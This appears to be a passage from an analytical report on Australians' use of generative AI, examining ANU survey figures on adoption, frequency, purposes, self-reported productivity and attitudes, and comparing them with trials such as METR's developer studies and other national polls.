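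Men and women were equally likely to have used generative AI, although more men (61.5%) than women (44.2%) described themselves as interested or very interested in new technology. Roy Morgan's *AI usage shows an even gender split* (2026) similarly found that men made up 50.3% of AI users and women 49.7%. auDA had found an eight-point gap between men and women in early 2025, but any gender difference is small compared with the difference between young and old.

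### How the gaps overlap

Like the Index's figures, these are raw percentages, so each gap partly reflects the others. Older people, for example, are less likely to have a degree or to live in a capital city. To separate the effects, researchers need a statistical model that compares people who are alike in every recorded trait but one. Herrington and colleagues describe such models for opinions of generative AI, but publish no such results for its use.

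Figures from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) give an idea of how age overlaps with education and where people live. According to ABS's *Education and Work, Australia*, 78% of women aged 25 to 29 had a qualification beyond school in 2024, compared with 51% of women aged 65 to 74. The difference was smaller among men (72% and 61%). The median age in June 2025 was lower in the capital cities (37.0) than in the rest of the country (42.1), according to ABS's *Regional population by age and sex* (2026).

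Differences in age can create a gap in use between education levels. Suppose that use depends only on age, and that 60% of people under 55 and 20% of older people have used generative AI. If 70% of graduates but only 40% of early school leavers are under 55, then 48% of graduates and 36% of early school leavers will have used it. The gap is 12 points, even though education has no effect. The real gap is 42 points, which is probably too large for age to explain alone.

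The same reasoning applies to the 13.7-point gap between the capital cities and elsewhere. In 2017, people in major cities were about twice as likely to have a degree as people in the regions, according to Universities Australia, which represents the country's universities. The figure is old, but such a large difference has probably not disappeared.

ANU's published breakdowns imply that about 30% of its weighted sample had a degree, and that 41% of those without one had used generative AI, 26 percentage points fewer than among graduates. If city people are still twice as likely as people elsewhere to have a degree, about 36% of them have one, compared with 18% elsewhere. Multiplying that 18-point difference by the 26-point gap in use suggests that the difference in degrees alone would make use about five points higher in cities.

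City people are also younger. The ABS reports that 38% of them are aged 20 to 44, compared with 30% elsewhere, which might account for another three or four points of the gap. Young adults are more likely to be graduates, so the effects of age and education overlap, and their combined effect is smaller than their sum. Comparing people of the same age and education might still remove about half of the gap between the cities and the rest of the country.

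Education alone can't explain the age gap. Even if nobody over 65 had finished Year 12, their education would lead us to expect about 24.5% of them to have used generative AI, the average for early school leavers of all ages. The actual figures for older people are well below that. Something else about being older must matter, such as being retired or being used to managing without a chatbot.

Some of the Index's comparisons are also harder to interpret because the groups overlap. Thomas and colleagues found that 33.9% of people with disability had recently used generative AI, compared with 45.6% of people overall. Disability is more common in old age, so age explains some of that difference.

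### When users started

ANU asked users whether they had first used generative AI three or more years ago, two years ago, one year ago, six months ago or less than six months ago. Multiplying the running total of their answers by 48.6% gives a rough history of adoption. The last column shows what other surveys found at about the same time.

| Date | Users who recalled having started | As a share of all adults | Other surveys |
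|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 9.1% | 4.4% | |
| October 2023 | 32.6% | 15.8% | 38% (Google and Ipsos) |
| October 2024 | 67.7% | 32.9% | 49% (Google and Ipsos) |
| April 2025 | 86.5% | 42.0% | 56% (auDA, February–March) |
| October 2025 | 100% | 48.6% | |

The top row is hard to believe, because 4.4% of adults, or close to a million people, recalled using generative AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some of them may well have tried an early image generator such as DALL-E, but most were probably rounding. Someone who started using ChatGPT in January 2023 had been using it for two years and nine months, and the nearest answer they could choose was three years.

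Among people who knew of generative AI before the survey, 22.4% said they had first heard of it at least three years earlier. Another 18.4% said they had first heard of it no more than about six months earlier, although ChatGPT had been famous for more than two years by then. Perhaps they had known of the product before they learned the term.

In the middle of the table, by contrast, ANU's users seem to have started later than other surveys suggest. Google and Ipsos put use at 38% in late 2023, more than twice the share of ANU's respondents who recalled having started by then. People often remember events as more recent than they were, an error survey researchers call telescoping. Google's samples may also have contained too many keen users, and its question about "an AI application" was slightly broader.

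The share of adults who had used generative AI rose by almost 16 points in the year before the survey, going by the start dates people recalled. If people remembered starting later than they did, the true rise was smaller. But the other surveys can't be exactly right either, because a share of 49% in October 2024 would mean that almost nobody started in the following year. The recalled dates are good evidence that use spread quickly after 2022, but not of how many people started in any particular year.

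### How often they used it

Students were the most frequent users. In the table, the work figures cover users with a job, and the study figures cover users who were students.

| How often | At work | For study | "All users" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 9.8% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Most days | 23.4% | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| A day or two a week | 24.3% | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Less than once a week | 42.5% | 29.2% | 48.2% |

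It is not clear what the last column measures. Herrington and colleagues say they asked how often people used generative AI at work, as students and at home, but they give results for work, study and "all users" and do not mention home again. The "all users" figures are most likely the answers about home, because only that question applied to every user.

The figures more likely describe use at home than use across all three settings combined. Anyone who uses generative AI every day in one setting also uses it every day overall, so a combined daily share would be at least 9.8% among users with jobs and at least 13.6% among students. The average could still be 8.6%, but only if daily use was rare among users who neither worked nor studied.

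On either reading, 51.8% of users, or 25.2% of all adults, reported using generative AI at least once a week. If the figures cover only home use, the share who used it weekly for any purpose was higher, but the published percentages don't show by how much.

Some people who answered "less than once a week" had probably stopped using generative AI. The four published answers add up to 100% and don't include "never", so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never used it again had no better answer to choose.

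### What they used it for

ANU asked users about twelve activities for work, study or job hunting and eight at home. Looking for facts or information came first in both lists, and writing communications such as emails came second when ranked by daily use. The table shows a selection.

| Activity | Setting | Ever | At least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for facts or information | Work or study | 84.6% | 53.2% |
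| Writing communications | Work or study | 68.7% | 40.3% |
| Interpreting, translating or summarising text | Work or study | 70.6% | 39.3% |
| Generating new ideas | Work or study | 69.0% | 39.0% |
| Writing reports, essays and similar documents | Work or study | 60.0% | 31.7% |
| Computer programming | Work or study | 41.9% | 24.1% |
| Seeking information or facts | Home | 82.2% | 48.7% |
| Writing communications | Home | 60.3% | 31.2% |
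| Generating graphics | Home | 51.0% | 25.1% |
| Planning holidays | Home | 50.4% | 20.9% |
| Planning meals | Home | 39.7% | 23.2% |

Information search clearly ranks first. At work or in study, writing communications, working with existing text and generating ideas are within about two points of one another on both measures, too close for the survey to rank them reliably.

These percentages also make some activities look more common than they are. The published shares seem to leave out respondents who said they didn't do an activity at all, with or without AI, so the figure for programming is probably a share of users who do some programming, not of all users. The share for programming was lower in the Index, where Thomas and colleagues found that 19.9% of recent users had produced computer code with generative AI, while 82.6% had produced text and 41.5% images.

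A few answers look careless. In the survey, 3.1% of users who plan holidays said they do so with generative AI every day. Some may have been planning a long trip, but more likely a few respondents clicked the same answer all the way down the list. Daily figures of 3% or 4% for other activities may be unreliable for the same reason.

We can be much more confident that information search was the most common purpose, because it also ranked first in auDA's survey and in the Index. Mancini reported in *Australia Sees Significant AI Growth* that 59% of Australians in Google's 2024 survey with Ipsos were excited about AI that helps them find information online.

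### A reference book more than a friend

Users' descriptions of generative AI fit how they used it. When ANU offered them six analogies, 47.1% chose "information resource", 21.2% chose "personal assistant" and 10.8% chose "collaborator". Smaller groups chose friend or confidante (6.9%), advisor (5.8%) or coach (3.9%).

Another 4.4% answered in their own words, and some of these answers were unfriendly. Eight people wrote "enemy", two wrote "nemesis", and one called generative AI "an unpleasant necessity these days".

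The 6.9% who chose friend or confidante make up about 3% of all adults. Respondents could pick only one analogy, so this group probably excludes someone who mostly looks up recipes but sometimes talks to a chatbot about a bad day. The Index asked about the activity itself and found a similar figure, 8.6% of recent users. This suggests that companionship was a minority use, though it still involved several hundred thousand people.

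A much larger group, 39.4% of users, said they used generative AI "in a conversational way". Herrington and colleagues don't explain how respondents understood the phrase. It could include practical exchanges, such as asking a chatbot to shorten an email and then to make it more polite, as well as chatting for company.

### What people understood and noticed

Most Australians said they had at least a basic understanding of generative AI, but few said they understood it very well. In the ANU survey, 45.7% of adults claimed a basic understanding, 24.6% a moderate one and 6.6% a very good one. These groups total 76.9%, compared with the 48.6% who had used generative AI, so at least 28% of adults claimed some understanding of a technology they had never chosen to use.

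The share who said they had at least a moderate understanding of generative AI fell from 48.2% among people aged 18 to 24 to 10.1% among those 75 and over. It was 43.5% among graduates and 17.4% among people who had not finished Year 12 or gained another qualification. Men were more likely than women to say so (34.3% against 27.8%), though they were no more likely to have used the technology. ANU didn't test anyone's knowledge, so these figures measure confidence as much as understanding. Women may know less about generative AI than men, or they may rate their knowledge more modestly.

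Just over half of adults (54.8%) said they were aware when they were interacting with AI built into other products. The share was 67.9% among people under 35 and 49.1% among those 35 and over. It was 64.8% among graduates and 38.3% among people without Year 12 or another qualification. Age and education still made a difference after Herrington and colleagues accounted for whether people had used generative AI themselves.

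The researchers suggest that using generative AI helps people recognise it elsewhere. This is plausible because a regular ChatGPT user may spot the style of an AI summary. But the survey can't show that use causes the awareness, because people who are curious about technology are more likely both to try a chatbot and to notice one. Someone who answered no may also have had nothing to notice because they rarely use products with AI in them.

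### What people expected to do next

Most users expected to use generative AI more over the following 12 months, with 42.0% expecting an increase and a further 17.9% expecting a substantial increase. Another 35.4% expected no change, and fewer than 5% expected to use it less.

Non-users were much less keen than users. Almost two-thirds of them (64.5%) expected not to use generative AI at all in the following year, 34.1% expected to use it a little, and only 1.4% expected to use it a lot. Since non-users made up 51.4% of adults, those who expected not to use it at all were about 33% of all adults.

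Non-users with a positive view of generative AI were much more likely to expect to start using it (75.8%) than those with a negative view (26.5%). But only 18.7% of non-users had a positive view, so they made up about 40% of the people who expected to start. The rest had neutral or negative views, and some of them may have expected an employer or a course to require it.

These answers imply an upper limit on adoption over the following year. The 35.5% of non-users who expected to start made up 18.2% of all adults. If all of them started and nobody else did, the share of adults who had ever used generative AI would rise from 48.6% to 66.8% by October 2026. That growth would be slightly faster than in the year before the survey, judging by when users recalled starting.

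The real figure could be higher or lower, because many people who say they will try something never do, and some who rule it out change their minds when someone shows them how it works. Nearly all of the potential new users also expected to use generative AI only a little, so even if the share who had ever used it reached 67%, the share using it every week could rise by much less.

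## Whether generative AI improves work and study

Most Australians who had used generative AI said it saved them time, but only about half of employed users said it improved their work. Researchers in other countries have measured gains in some kinds of work. They have also found that people can believe they are working faster with AI when they are working more slowly, and that students who do better in practice with AI sometimes do worse in the exam.

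### What users said

ANU asked every respondent who had used generative AI whether it saves them time. Herrington and colleagues report that 72.2% agreed, including 21.5% who agreed strongly, while 6.4% disagreed and the rest neither agreed nor disagreed.

Users were less positive about generative AI's effect on the quality of their work. Of those with jobs, 51.9% agreed that it improves how well they do their job, and 20.0% disagreed. Of the students, 59.9% agreed that it helps them as students, and 16.0% disagreed. Using a chatbot to write a routine email, for example, may save time without making the email better.

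ANU's announcement uses "most" for a narrow majority of workers. The report doesn't give the number of employed users who answered the question, but the survey had about 1,740 users (48.6% of 3,577 people). If 1,200 of them had jobs, the margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points either way, for a range from 49.1% to 54.7%, and weighting would widen it a little. The true share could therefore be slightly below half. Herrington and colleagues are more careful in the report itself, where they write of "a slight majority". The student majority is more certain, because even if only 300 students answered, the margin of about 5.5 points would still leave the share above half.

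ANU asked the people who said they saved time how they used it. The most common answer was free personal time (63.2%), followed by more complex tasks (59.3%), more of the same task (58.1%) and more creative tasks (54.6%). ANU's press release left out personal time, which makes it seem that the saved time went back into work.

Respondents could agree with as many of these uses as they liked. The four percentages add up to 235%, so respondents agreed with more than two uses on average. The answers don't show how people divided the time they saved. Someone who saved an hour, then watched television for 55 minutes and spent five minutes on a harder task, could agree with two of the uses.

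### Which workers reported a gain

Among employed users of generative AI, 61.0% of managers and professionals said it improved their work, compared with 43.1% of other workers. Managers and professionals were also more likely to have used it (70.3%, compared with 51.8%). About 43% of all managers and professionals had therefore used it and reported an improvement, compared with about 22% of all other workers.

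The 43% is nearly double the 22% because managers and professionals were 1.36 times as likely to have used generative AI, and the users among them were 1.42 times as likely to report a gain. These two differences contribute about equally to the gap.

The same multiplication for each occupation gives the last column of this table.

| Occupation | Had used it | Users who said it improved their work | Share of all workers in the occupation |
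|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 66.8% | 62.4% | 42% |
| Professionals | 72.5% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Technicians and trade workers | 59.3% | 35.3% | 21% |
| Community and personal service workers | 58.0% | 47.7% | 28% |
| Clerical and administrative workers | 49.3% | 47.9% | 24% |
| Sales workers | 54.0% | 42.5% | 23% |
| Machine operators and drivers | 47.0% | 32.9% | 15% |
| Labourers | 44.4% | 39.5% | 18% |

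Many of these groups were small, and Herrington and colleagues warn of large errors. They also left out 124 people who chose "other" as their occupation. Managers and professionals differ from everyone else by too much to be chance, but the order of the other six occupations could easily change in another survey.

The published figures imply that managers and professionals made up about 41% of workers. If so, about 31% of all workers had used generative AI and thought it improved how well they did their job. That is far below "most", and it is the better figure for describing the whole workforce.

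### Feeling faster and being faster

The clearest test of whether people can tell how much time AI saves them comes from software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an American organisation that studies what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

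The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their own code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute than it might in an ordinary office. An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task, and those with AI needed about 21% less time, though again with a wide margin of error. Both results may be right, because Google's engineers worked on a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on their own projects.

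The slowdown METR found is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In August 2025, two months before ANU's survey, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more).

Both ranges include zero, but the trial probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had made refusing easier by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but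 that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

Experienced developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower, even though they had just finished the work, and this is the finding from that trial that still holds. ANU's respondents had to answer a similar question from memory, many of them about a tool they used less than once a week.

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can exaggerate the benefit, because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may not have been worth a week's work, or even an hour's. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of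 their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

METR found these people through its own networks, X and the software site GitHub, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied, so keen users were probably over-represented. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

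METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined tasks that seven staff members did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated how long the tasks would have taken without it. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to about 13 times as long as the tasks took with Claude Code. The author treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain and thinks the true gain was substantially lower.

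A person who saves time may also create work for somebody else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on writing software with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A developer might answer ANU's question honestly without counting any of this, although some of the senior people ANU interviewed did describe having to correct AI output.

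### Where researchers have measured gains

The best-known evidence that generative AI improves work comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents received the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

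Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained the most, resolving 30% more per hour. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When a technical fault stopped it working, those who had used it kept some of their improvement, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers were politer and less likely to ask for a manager. Their study is much stronger evidence than a worker's opinion, but it covers one firm and an assistant built for a single task.

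*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI made service faster and improved customers' ratings, but customers were no less likely to have to come back about the same problem. This raises a problem with how researchers measure quality, because customers may mistake a pleasant conversation for a solved problem. Workers who judge their own performance by how the conversation went could make the same mistake.

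Experiments with less educated workers have also found large gains. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave a business problem to 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with AI did better, and people with less education improved the most.

Managers and professionals were the most likely to report a gain in the ANU survey, but that doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments. Everyone in the experiments did the same task, whereas ANU's respondents did different jobs. A labourer might gain more than a lawyer from using AI to write a report and still gain less over a working week, because labourers rarely write reports. Professionals may therefore have reported gains more often without being better at using AI. The experiments also don't show that AI was narrowing the gap between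 occupations in Australia.

Some people gain nothing from AI even when everyone does the same task. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with either AI or traditional resources. AI improved the average result, but some participants gained little or did worse. Participants' skill at getting useful answers from the AI and checking them predicted who would benefit, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving participants maps of how the concepts fitted together made the results less uneven. The 20.0% of employed users in Australia who disagreed that AI improved their work may therefore include people who used it badly as well as people whose jobs had no use for it.

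### From saved time to pay and productivity

If AI makes workers more productive, the benefit should eventually appear in economic records, and Denmark's are unusually good. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of their pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed most likely to matter, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development.

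Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who didn't use them. They found no effect from using a chatbot, and they could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on pay or hours. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Users did earn more than non-users, by about 9% where employers encouraged use and 4% where they didn't, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out.

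The time savings may still have been real. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, drew on the same surveys. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* says users reported saving an average of only 2.8% of their working time, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. If employers passed on less than about 70% of that gain, the effect on pay would be too small for the study to rule out.

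The 2.8% also helps interpret ANU's 72.2%. ANU asked whether generative AI saves time but not how much, so a user who saves five minutes a month can agree as readily as one who saves an hour a day. Nearly three-quarters of users could be right that it saves them time even if the average saving is small.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of users moved the time they saved to other tasks at work, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. In the ANU survey, 63.2% of those who saved time agreed that they used it as personal time. The Danish survey covered chatbots at work, while ANU's question covered every kind of use, including tasks such as planning a week's meals, where the time saved is already the user's own. Australian workers may also take more of the benefit as leisure, but the two surveys are too different to show whether they do.

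AI also created new work for some of the Danish workers, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Ten per cent of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work, mostly because their students were using one. ANU's survey asked only users about benefits, so it left out extra work like this.

Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in four countries, including Australia. Many of the firms had adopted generative AI but reported limited effects on employment or productivity so far.

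Australia's national productivity figures don't show whether generative AI improves work either. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian National Accounts* (2026), output per hour worked rose by 0.6% in the year to September 2026. Growth was even weaker in the year to March, at 0.3%, according to the Productivity Commission figure given in Australian Herald's *Australia's labor productivity down 0.6 pct in Q1* (2026).

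A rough calculation shows why the effect of AI can't be seen in these numbers. ANU's occupation figures imply that about 59% of workers had used generative AI. If each of them saved 2.8% of their working time, as the Danish users reported, and used all of that time productively, output per hour would be about 1.7% higher. That is a little under 0.6% a year over the three years between the launch of ChatGPT and the ANU survey. The real effect could be smaller, because the Danish workers were in the occupations most suited to chatbots, or larger by now, because the tools have improved. Output per hour fell by 0.6% in the March quarter of 2026 and rose by 0.9% in the September quarter, so an effect of this size would be indistinguishable from ordinary quarterly changes.

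### Better homework and uncertain learning

ANU asked students whether generative AI helped them "as a student", which could mean saving time, getting better marks or learning more. A student whose chatbot writes a good essay saves time, but may learn less about the subject than one who works through the essay alone.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty mathematics classes at a school in Turkey in late 2023, in four 90-minute sessions. During practice, one group had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another had a version instructed to give teacher-written hints instead of solutions, and a third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

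Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely removed this harm. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI had scored 30 out of 100 in practice and 60 in the exam, those with the ordinary chatbot would have scored about 44 in practice and 50 in the exam.

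Bastani and colleagues attribute the result to students using the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work, reports that students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned. Many of them would presumably have agreed with ANU's statement that AI helped them, and it did help them on the practice problems.

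Other trials have had results more favourable to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the computer labs allowed AI. Students then took a test without AI, and those from the labs that had allowed it averaged about 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the averages were 53.9% and 50.0%.

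Students who mainly asked the AI to explain things kept their advantage, while those who mainly had it write for them did not. That fits the Turkish result, but the evidence is weak. About 70% of the students who could use AI did so, and only 9% of those users, or about seven people, mainly had it write for them. These students had also chosen to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

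The students in this trial judged AI's effect more accurately than METR's developers did. Contractor and Reyes asked them how much access to AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. The average answer from students who had been allowed to use AI was close to the measured effect, while those without access overestimated the benefit. This suggests that users' self-reports are not always wrong, at least when people have just taken a test that gives them some idea of what they know.

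The time limit may help explain why AI did more good here than in Turkey. Students with and without AI spent about the same time learning, and the AI users shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. At home, a student can finish the assignment and stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks for signs of this in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online system for learning mathematics. It compares word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on a graph, which are harder to give to one.

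As generative AI spread, students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25%. If 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% would after that fall. In unsupervised tests the odds rose sharply, as one would expect if students were getting answers from AI. The researchers didn't control who used AI, so the evidence is less direct than a trial. But it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would both lower supervised results and raise unsupervised ones.

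*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial with 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs. Earlier access to AI help raised homework scores by about 2.6 points, with no detectable gain in the exam that followed. A trial of this size could have missed a small benefit, but the results give no reason to treat better homework as proof of learning.

The 59.9% of student users in Australia who said AI helped them could include people who learned more, people who learned less and people who only finished sooner. ANU didn't ask about marks or test anyone, so the Australian data can't distinguish these groups.

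### What would bias users' answers

People who expect to benefit from generative AI are the first to try it, and those who gain nothing tend to stop, so users are not a random group. In a hypothetical workplace of 100 people, AI would improve the work of 40. If 35 of those 40 try it, along with 20 of the other 60, then 35 of the 55 users, or 64%, will report a gain. If a manager gave AI to everyone because of that figure, only 40% would benefit.

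The ANU survey is less prone to this problem than a survey of current users would be. Its questions about benefits went to everyone who had ever used generative AI, so people who had tried it and given up could still disagree that it helped, if they remembered trying it. But a survey of users can't show what the half of the population that has never used it would gain.

The wording may also have raised the level of agreement. Respondents rated statements such as "Generative AI saves time", and some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Pollsters can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as "Generative AI wastes my time". Herrington and colleagues don't mention doing so.

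Some biases can lead people to underrate AI. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in early 2023 and found it useless would have judged a much weaker tool than the one available in October 2025. Users may also take for granted small savings that they would miss if the tool disappeared. METR's developers turned down paid work that required them to do without AI, which is better evidence than a survey answer that they valued the tools, but doesn't measure how much they produced.

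The differences between groups in the ANU survey are easier to trust than the reported levels of benefit. If professionals and labourers overestimate their gains to a similar degree, professionals still benefit more often. The answers also explain fairly well why people keep using generative AI, since people decide whether to use a chatbot again based on whether it seemed to help. To learn how much time it saved, ANU would have had to ask for estimates in minutes and preferably check some of them against measured times.

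## Attitudes to generative AI and what limits its use

In October 2025, ANU found that more Australians viewed generative AI positively (35.8%) than negatively (28.5%). That month, 65% told another pollster that AI creates more problems than it solves. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the pollsters asked different questions and only ANU offered a neutral answer. ANU also found that two-thirds of adults thought concerns about personal data limited their use of generative AI, though at least a fifth of them had used it.

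### Who viewed it favourably

ANU asked people for their views straight after giving them its definition of generative AI. Herrington and colleagues report that 35.7% chose the neutral answer, and they take this as a sign that many Australians are still forming an opinion. That is probably true of some, but a person who likes AI translation and hates deepfakes could also choose the neutral answer.

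| Group | Positive | Neither | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 49.0% | 32.8% | 18.2% |
| Aged 35 to 54 | 39.8% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Aged 55 and over | 21.2% | 38.7% | 40.1% |
| Degree | 52.2% | 29.2% | 18.6% |
| Year 12 or non-degree qualification | 32.1% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| Neither Year 12 nor a qualification | 20.4% | 41.1% | 38.5% |
| Another language at home | 53.8% | 31.0% | 15.2% |
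| English only at home | 32.2% | 36.5% | 31.3% |

These differences by age, education and language remained when the researchers compared people with the same level of interest in new technology. Women and people outside the capital cities were also less positive, but those differences disappeared in the same comparison. This second result is hard to interpret because generative AI was the first example in the question about interest in new technology. People may have said they weren't interested because they dislike generative AI.

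### Whether use improves opinion

Among people who had used generative AI, 54.7% viewed it positively, compared with 18.7% of those who had not. Dudley-Nicholson reported that Mel Silva, who runs Google in Australia and New Zealand, believes experience with the technology is helping to shift opinions. ANU's figures are equally consistent with the reverse explanation, that people who already viewed generative AI positively were more likely to use it.

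About 49 of every 100 adults had used generative AI, and 27 of those 49 viewed it positively, compared with ten of the 51 who had not used it. These results could arise because people who already liked generative AI were more likely to try it, or because trying it made people like it more. If nobody's opinion changed, 37 people liked it from the start, and 27 of them tried it, along with 22 of the other 63. If users instead started out with the same opinions as non-users, nine of the 49 liked it beforehand and trying it won over another 18.

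Age could also explain part of the pattern, since young people are more likely both to use generative AI and to like it. But users were still more positive than non-users in a model that accounted for age, education and other traits, so age can't explain all of it. People's opinion of generative AI probably affects whether they start using it, since non-users with a positive view were far more likely to expect to start.

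Australians have become more negative about AI as its use has spread. According to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians thought in 2026 that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits to society, up from 52% in 2024. Silva could still be right, because news about scams or job losses may have made everyone more negative while experience with AI made users more positive. To find out, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after they started using AI, or give access to a randomly chosen group.

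### Why Roy Morgan found a more hostile public

Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 adults by text message between 2 and 4 October 2025, just before ANU's fieldwork began. Half read the statement that AI overall "creates more problems than it solves", and half read the reverse, to offset people's tendency to agree with statements. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 65% took the negative view and 35% the positive one. Its charts show only "agree" and "disagree" responses.

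If ANU's neutral respondents had been forced to choose and had split evenly, 46% of adults would have been negative. Even if all of them had chosen the negative side, the total would have been 64.2%. The lack of a neutral option can therefore explain Roy Morgan's result by itself only if nearly all neutral respondents leaned negative.

The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026. Its question about risks and benefits was similar to the Lowy Institute's, but respondents could also answer "unsure".

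| Survey | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrington and colleagues, October 2025 | 35.8% | 28.5% | 35.7% |
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 35% | 65% | Not offered |
| Safe AI Campaign, January 2026 | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| Lowy Institute, 2026 | 34% | 64% | Not offered |

The favourable share hardly changes. Comparing the last two rows suggests that about 18 of the 21 points of unsure people would have chosen "risks" if they had to pick. If ANU's neutral respondents had leaned the same way, about 59% of its sample would have been negative, which is much closer to Roy Morgan's 65%. The comparison is rough, since the samples differ and one sponsor is a campaign for AI safety rules. (Its executive summary also turns the 46% into "most".)

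In the same survey, 36% of respondents preferred strict rules for AI when they could also choose a balanced approach. When the pollster asked those who chose balance which way they leaned, the total for strict rules rose to 69%.

Minderoo's *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025) describes focus groups in which people tended to become more negative about AI as they talked. Focus groups aren't representative, and a few worried people can influence the rest. Still, this shift is consistent with the idea that Australians with no firm view of AI tend to lean against it when pressed.

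The neutral option can't explain young adults' answers, though. In ANU's survey, 49.0% of people aged 18 to 34 viewed generative AI positively, so at most 51.0% could have chosen the negative side if there had been no neutral option. Yet Roy Morgan found that at least 62% of every age group thought AI creates more problems than it solves. Unless the samples are very different, more than one in ten young adults must view generative AI positively while thinking that AI as a whole creates more problems than it solves.

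That combination is reasonable because ANU asked about tools that produce "high-quality" text and images, while Roy Morgan asked about AI in general, which includes facial recognition and weapons. The Safe AI Campaign's respondents made a similar distinction, as 48% called AI positive for society but only 33% thought its benefits outweighed its risks.

Asking about people's own lives made less difference. When Roy Morgan asked whether AI created more problems than it solved "for you personally", 61% still took the negative side. (The release also quotes the company's chief executive giving this figure as 69%, which appears to be a slip.)

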